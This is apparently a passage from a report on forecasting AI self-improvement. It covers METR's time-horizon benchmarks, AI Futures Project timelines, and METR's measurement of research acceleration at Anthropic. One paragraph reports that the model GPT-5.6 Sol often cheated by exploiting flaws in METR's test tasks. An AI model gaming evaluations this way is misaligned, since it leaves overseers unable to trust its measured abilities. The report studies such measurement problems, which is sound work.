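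Real observers can't easily count improvements. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. An observer would have to decide whether to count 722 new ideas, 719, 372 or some much smaller number of important ones. AI research results are also hard to count, and companies keep most of them private.

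The underlying model is idealised too. It assumes that improvements are independent and never make the software worse, that ε stays constant, and that researchers never run short of computing power or data. Nobody has measured h, the typical size of an improvement, although the length of the warning depends heavily on it. The model also allows the waits to shrink towards zero, which Ord considers very unlikely for generation times. If each improvement doubles A, the third wait already averages less than the three months a training run takes.

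## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Outsiders can test the models an AI company releases, even though they can't count the improvements made inside it. METR tests models by estimating how long a task each one can complete, and forecasters extend the trend to predict when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has called METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports.

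### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. An AI system usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and times them on tasks that a computer can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then makes six attempts at every task, with much the same instructions and tools as the people had, and METR checks the results for cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which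 can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve reaches 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes at its release in August 2025. These values give k ≈ 0.81, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

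The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks near the horizon, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time a task takes humans is a useful measure of its difficulty because it predicts whether a model will succeed. In its post of the same title (2025), METR explains that AI systems struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. METR therefore doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one.

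### The series and its doubling times

METR has changed its tasks since 2025, so a time horizon or doubling time means little unless the version of the task set is given. The first version, TH1, had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, and retested 14 models (METR, 2026).

| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | 95% range, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
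| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Most of the new values lie within the old margins of error, but the estimated horizons fell for early models and rose for recent ones, which makes the trend steeper.

| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
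| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using TH1 values for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days largely because the test suite changed. The larger gap between these estimates and the 196-day one comes from the period chosen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, so the acceleration was also visible in the old suite. He had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by that month, more than three times GPT-5's horizon.

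METR found a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026), so the January figures in the tables are somewhat too high for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours.

By then the suite was running out of difficult tasks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated. TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that spring, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it now warns that higher values are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that only five tasks in the suite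 take 16 hours or more.

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to interpret because the model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tasks. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

METR responded to the ceiling by writing new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results from a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account of these results. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take people about one working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

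### From twelve hours to a working year

From 12 hours, it takes 3.8 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours and 7.4 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table starts from early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (TH1.1, models since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months (a common estimate in 2026) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
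| 196 days (all models since 2019) | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The choice of trend shifts the projected date when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year by 26 months. Error in the starting point matters less, because the margin of error in Claude Opus 4.5's task length spans a factor of about four, or two doublings, which is eight months on the middle trend.

The November results provide a rough check. A 40-hour week is 1.7 doublings above 12 hours, so AI should have reached tasks of that length in July 2026 on the fastest trend, in September on the middle one, and in January 2027 on the slowest. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September. The slowest trend therefore looks wrong for 2026, unless the new tasks are easier for AI than old ones of the same length. It could still be right for later years, because companies have recently made large increases in the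 computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep up that rate of increase once it takes up most of the budget.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes every date in the table later. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, 3.4 doublings below its 50% horizon. That gap adds ten months on the fastest trend and almost 22 months on the slowest.

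### AI 2027 and its upward-bending curve

The AI Futures Project published the best-known forecast to use these data, the scenario *AI 2027*, in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, coding systems become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

One of the curves behind these dates bends upwards even on a logarithmic chart, because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A serious argument for this kind of curve is that people can carry out projects of any length, so an AI at least as good as people at every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Ord observes that an infinite horizon would still not mean unlimited intelligence.

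In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the blogger titotal objected that the forecasters had given little justification for assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, although this assumption alone does much to produce an early date. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings take 4/0.1 = 40 months in total, whatever the starting point. A model with a 12-hour horizon reaches a working year in 22 months. A model with a 12-second horizon, 3,600 times shorter, reaches it in 35 months. If the doubling time stayed at four months, the weaker model would be almost four years behind instead of 13 months.

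METR's data didn't favour such a curve at the time. An exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. When GPT-5 came out that August, a commenter replying to tdo pointed out that AI 2027's curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would manage eight times GPT-5's score in four months. No model did, and METR's figure for GPT-5.2, released in December, was 55 minutes.

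But the curve was only a few months early, despite its weak theoretical support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam reads METR's 80% value for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, as four hours. This doesn't show that the 10% is right, since a faster exponential also gets from 25 minutes to four hours in that time.

### How the AI Futures Model works

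The project replaced its forecast with a new one, the AI Futures Model, around the end of 2025. It has three stages.

The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model relates METR's horizon to effective compute. The forecasters choose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model converts it into the effective compute required. Effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the coding.

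The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would choose, without any human researchers, over a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Between the two stages, people still contribute mainly "research taste", the ability to pick the experiments worth running. The model estimates how quickly AI's taste improves relative to the range among human researchers.

In the last stage, AI systems that do research develop better successors. The model covers progress to AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, and then to superintelligence. As described earlier, the outcome depends on whether the research workforce improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

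| Step | Input | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Today's horizon | METR's tests | Measured, within the limits of the suite |
| Growth of the horizon with effective compute | Results for past models | Fitted, though forecasters choose how far the curve bends |
| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | One year at 80% success, for Kokotajlo in April 2026 | Judged |
| Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | Growth of research taste | Mostly judged |
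| Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence | Returns to further research | Extrapolated from human research, with much judgement |

Inputs set by judgment can change a lot on little evidence. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

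A plain exponential gives an estimate of each change's effect. Starting from an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, reaching three working years takes 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old pace and 49 at the new one. Reducing the requirement to one working year saves another six months. The faster pace, which is the better-supported change, therefore had about three times the effect of the lower requirement. With both changes, the requirement is met 43 months after February 2026, in September 2029, which is still later than the mid-2028 median that Kokotajlo then gave for an Automated Coder. The rest of the difference has to come from the assumptions that doublings get shorter and that AI speeds up its own development.

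By August the forecasters were trying to rely less on horizons. They conceded much of titotal's point in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, which says that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It adds that people disagree strongly about how far the trend bends, and that this can lead to vastly different dates.

Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If AI now makes engineers twice as fast and that difference doubles every six months, uplift goes from 2 to 3, 5 and then 9 over a year and a half. Uplift is closer than a test score to what they want to predict, but much of the evidence for it is engineers' opinions of their own speed. They also tried using AI companies' revenue as a guide.

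### The forecast changes in November

| Update | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The rows for April and August aren't directly comparable, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is the harder achievement. The November revision is much larger than it looks beside the others, because it came less than three months after the previous one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute it mainly to METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the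 chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

They then predicted the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
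| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the rows use evidence from one company, much of it from its own staff. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's assessment. Anyone who doubts the 1.7 figure also has reason to doubt several of the rows.

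The last row needs particular care because the forecasters produced it by running their old model many times and discarding the runs that didn't match the speed-up estimated for November. This method is sound if the model is right and only its inputs are uncertain. But the November speed-up had less than a 4% chance under this model, so the model itself may be wrong, and the few surviving runs may match the figure for the wrong reasons. Requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well moves the date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that survive the first filter. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the model's error and reached no firm conclusion.

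The project has also graded AI 2027 against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from early 2026, found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In November the project judged AI's speed-up of research to be five months ahead of the scenario. The first grade covers many benchmarks and other quantities over a year, while the second covers one uncertain estimate at one company. Giving the second grade more weight assumes that research speed matters more than everything else in the scenario. That could be true, since the scenario's intelligence explosion starts from research speed.

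### Clean tasks and real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic score, but most jobs depend on earlier conversations, knowledge of a particular code base and other people's opinions of the result. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that it succeeds substantially less often when a person judges the whole result than when a computer runs tests.

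Using the companies' own records, Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it may need only a tenth as long. Even after a tenfold adjustment, the benchmark horizons are still three to four times longer.

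A constant gap of a factor of 33 would only delay the forecasts, by about 20 months (five doublings at four months each). Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in those ranges, we can fit the kind of curve METR uses and roughly estimate both horizons.

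| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on two data points per month and fall far below the task lengths OpenAI reported, but they suggest that Naam and the forecasters could both be describing real trends. AI got much better at long tasks while still failing at a fair number of short ones. Researchers may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the success rate.

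Averages hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's systems succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those launching one, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that run its models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

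METR's November suite includes some work of this kind. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the AI Futures Model because choosing a worthwhile test is close to the model's definition of research taste, and its November extrapolation assumed that AI already had a fair amount of it. In the median run that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI's research taste equalled the median human researcher's by September. But a system could be poor at designing evaluations and still be good at choosing experiments that make models more efficient.

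METR has replied that time horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, but from different starting levels. If that holds for tasks that require judgement, weak results today imply a delay in AI's ability to complete them. This is difficult to test because a computer can't score attempts in fields where people disagree about the right answer.

### Half the time or nearly always

A 50% horizon is convenient because the fitted curve is most reliable where a model succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. It is little help in judging whether a model can do work where mistakes have serious consequences. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could make the estimate badly wrong.

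The fitted curves can't give reliable estimates of horizons at high success rates. Extended to 99%, they give 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 19 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon several times longer. The two values come from different versions of the task suite, but it is still hard to believe that the stronger model is less reliable on half-minute tasks. The curves probably have the wrong shape that far from the 50% point. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so, but this extrapolates from two fairly low success rates to a much higher one.

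Reliability matters more when results are slow or expensive to check. If a system proposes a faster training algorithm and a short experiment can show whether it works, a company can tolerate nine failures out of ten. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the same point about scientific breakthroughs, where any success would be transformative. If the only way to test an idea is a three-month training run, the company can tolerate very few failures, and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes is more relevant than a 50% horizon of a week.

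## Measuring the speed-up inside an AI company

Tests can show what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up research at a company that uses it. In 2026, METR tried to measure this speed-up directly at Anthropic. If AI has begun to improve AI, the company's records should show progress speeding up by more than its other inputs can explain.

### Access and redactions

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. According to Zvi, the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of training computation and algorithmic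 efficiency. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. METR adds that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Even someone with the full text might therefore not reach a firm answer.

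ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. Anthropic was also preparing to go public that month, so it had a financial interest in how people saw its progress.

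### Index growth of 1.9 times

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses models' benchmark scores to jointly estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. A model that does well where most others fail gets a high score. This lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks and keep tracking progress after older benchmarks become too easy.

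Each doubling of computation goes with about 4.5 more points on Epoch AI's index, so steady exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) comments on METR's chart and reads the recent trend as 29 points a year. If Anthropic's scale matches Epoch AI's, effective compute was doubling every 1.9 months at that rate, compared with every 3.5 months at the earlier rate.

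METR's figure of 1.9 means that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. The 95% interval applies only to METR's preferred analysis, and Bot Mutiny reports that other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Part of the acceleration is visible only in models the public can't use. The Indian Express describes three of them, codenamed Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, in August–September, and Model 4, in September–October. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

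Zvi writes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the larger Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that hard to maintain. But dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. Building a larger kind of model can raise the score once without making later research any faster, so it matters how much of the 1.9 came from such a jump. The internal models may also add less evidence than their number suggests, because Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay suspects that each shares its initial training with the public model of the same date.

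| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, after allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) |

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mention disagreements within METR about that judgement.

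All these estimates describe a year in which progress was faster than before, but they don't show that it was still speeding up at the end of that year. An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising, whereas a company that moves from one steady pace to another twice as fast has accelerated only once. METR did see signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, and lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too low.

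### Attributing the acceleration to AI

METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, so the extra progress must have come from better methods. This doesn't show that AI was the cause, because a company can also find better methods by hiring more people, giving them more computers for experiments, or making a lucky discovery.

METR calls its 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration substantially uncertain, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, though METR found them hard to interpret. Ajeya Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Outsiders can dispute the slope of the index, as dprkay does, but they have almost no information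 for checking the 80% figure.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not the size of the speed-up. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before, and 80% of the increase comes from AI. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes the company 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used the same number when they revised their forecast. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, it makes the company 2/1.5, or 1.3, times as fast. If the share stays at 80% but the overall pace is 1.3 or 3 times the old one, which are METR's outer values, AI makes the company 1.2 or 2.1 times as fast.

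METR had not expected this result, which counts in the assessment's favour. Its staff thought a clear acceleration would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and past progress had depended on growing computation.

### Twelvefold productivity

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model reported an average 12-fold gain, which is much larger than the effect the index shows. That average was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

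Work by METR gives good reasons to distrust such answers. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers felt that AI made them faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. They used the tools of early 2025, so the result is little evidence about today's models, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey by Anthropic and judged it to be little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small and the framing and coarse questions made the answers unreliable.

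Counting output is an unreliable way to measure the speed-up. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Even if the 12 is accurate, it can be consistent with a company that moves only 1.9 times as fast. The simplest explanation is Amdahl's law, which comes from an argument the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

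overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of the work can't be sped up, the whole can go at most twice as fast, however fast the other half becomes. With s = 12, the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.9 when p, the share of work that is sped up, is 52%. The remaining 48% might consist of waiting for experiments and training runs to finish, or of decisions that AI doesn't help with.

If Amdahl's law is the whole explanation, Anthropic has already had most of the benefit. A sixfold gain on the same 52% of the work gives a speed-up of 1.76. Doubling the gain to 12 adds only 0.14, and an infinite gain would bring the total to 2.07. But the 52% isn't fixed. If AI learned to choose experiments well enough that researchers needed fewer of them, researchers would spend less time waiting for experiments to finish.

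### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) starts from the same gap but reaches a much more dramatic conclusion. She accepts METR's finding that progress has about doubled, mostly because of AI, and infers from this how much AI must be helping researchers.

She first separates software from computation. If training computation grows at its old pace, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimates that it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to software having supplied half to two thirds of earlier progress. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about METR's figures.

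She then assumes that labour and computation for experiments contribute equally to software research, in the Cobb–Douglas form described earlier. If the supply of computation doesn't change, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to get 4 to 9 times as much done to go 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour counted for only a third, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, the pace would rise with the cube root of labour, and researchers would need to get 8 to 27 times as much done.

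Cotra also accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. She estimates that after several months the necessary gain would be around 10 times, with wide uncertainty, and notes that this is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12. This agreement is weak evidence, because her assumptions allow a wide range of values and the polls are unreliable.

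Amdahl's law and Cotra's assumptions give similar results for today's gains but very different results for larger ones. The figures in her column of this table are based on software supplying half of normal progress, and they leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed-up under Amdahl's law | Speed-up under Cotra's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.8 | 1.7 |
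| 12 times | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | No limit |

METR's result can't be used to choose between the columns, because both 1.9 and 2.2 are well inside its margin of error. The columns differ in whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, which it can't do at all under Amdahl's law but always can to some extent in the Cobb–Douglas form.

The last step is compounding, in which better AI speeds up researchers further, which leads to better AI. Cotra considers this a reasonable default. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. For this to happen, the gains from AI must also grow fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of research, and nothing else, such as the length of a training run, can hold up the process. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms,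 data or computation in the next twelve months. But its view changed several times as more information came in, and it isn't confident in this finding.

A simplified calculation shows how strong the compounding has to be. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles in steps, once after each fixed amount of further progress. The table gives the time needed to make progress that would have taken a given number of years at the old pace.

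| Progress, in years at the old pace | Pace stays at 2 times | Pace doubles after every 2 years' progress | Pace doubles after every year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 18 months | 11 months |
| 8 | 48 months | 22.5 months | 12 months |

If superintelligence is four years away at the old pace, it arrives within a year only in the last column. If it is two years away, even a constant doubled pace is enough. Forecasting that it will arrive within a year therefore requires estimating both how far away it is at the old pace and how much progress will accelerate. The later steps in the last column are shorter than a training run, so they could happen only if researchers found ways to improve models without training new ones.

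METR's data don't determine which column is right, because they give an average over a year. If the pace jumped to its new level in October 2025 and stayed there, there was no compounding during the year. If the pace instead rose continuously from its old level, doubling after each fixed amount of progress, and averaged 1.9 times that level, it would have ended the year at 4.3 times its old level. The equation would then give an infinite pace less than four months later. A current pace of 4.3 lies outside the range METR considers unsurprising, so the data count against this extreme case, but they allow a wide range of paths between it and a single jump.

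### Naam's case for a weaker loop

In September, before METR published its assessment, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He agrees that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that each further step takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. He also admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

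His factor is higher than the main estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who found that the loop had a little over half the strength it needed. But if engineers' time is only a third of research input, their calculation also makes the loop about five times too weak. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the assumed importance of researchers' time relative to computation. Cotra's column and Amdahl's law differ on the same assumption.

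The same calculation also works for the newer polls. If the reported gain doubled from six to 12 over about four months, while the index rose by 29 points a year, productivity doubled over roughly ten points. With r = 1, Cunningham and colleagues require research effort to double every 4.5 points. So even if the staff's reports are accurate, the feedback loop is about half as strong as an explosion requires. A threshold based on faster software progress would be lower, and the four months depends on a guess about when staff answered the earlier poll, but the 12 is weaker evidence of an explosion than it looks.

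Naam's later finding that AI does much worse on companies' own research tasks than on benchmarks raises a different doubt. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks that a computer or language model can grade, and is less sure what the acceleration means for messier work. It also reports that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone. An assistant that fails half the time can still save its user a lot of work, as long as the user notices the failures quickly. So Naam's and METR's findings could both be true, even within one company. But Naam can't test METR's result directly, because he used little data from Anthropic, which has not released records as detailed as OpenAI's.

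Public scores have risen more steadily. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's earlier rate on its own index was similar, at about 15 points a year (29 divided by 1.9). If Anthropic has gained an extra 14 points in a year, and the two scales are alike, its released models should by now have made the public trend steeper, unless they started well behind the leader. Unreleased models may account for some of the difference, as METR's data suggest. Their scores would reach the public index later, so outsiders could check the claim within months.

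Revenue has also been rising faster, but this may only reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic 10 times. As Anthropic's share increases, the combined growth rate approaches 10 times a year even if neither company speeds up. For example, if one company starts with nine tenths of the revenue and grows 3.5 times a year while the other grows 10 times, the total grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third. Todd considers it an open question whether Anthropic can keep growing at this rate once it supplies most of the revenue.

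### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up progress. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In a filing for its share sale, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

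METR's figure of 1.9 is inconclusive under the policy's definition of a speed-up, because it uses the average rate before October 2025 as its baseline instead of the fastest sustained rate. METR also suspects that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate before October 2025 was 20% above the average, the speed-up would be about 1.6 by the policy's definition.

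Anthropic's public statements about the threshold were firmer than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same risk report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

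The difference between 1.97 and 2 can decide whether a company has crossed its own threshold, even though it is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

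Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a flaw in how they rate it would affect the whole series. In an extrapolation quoted by Zvi, Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

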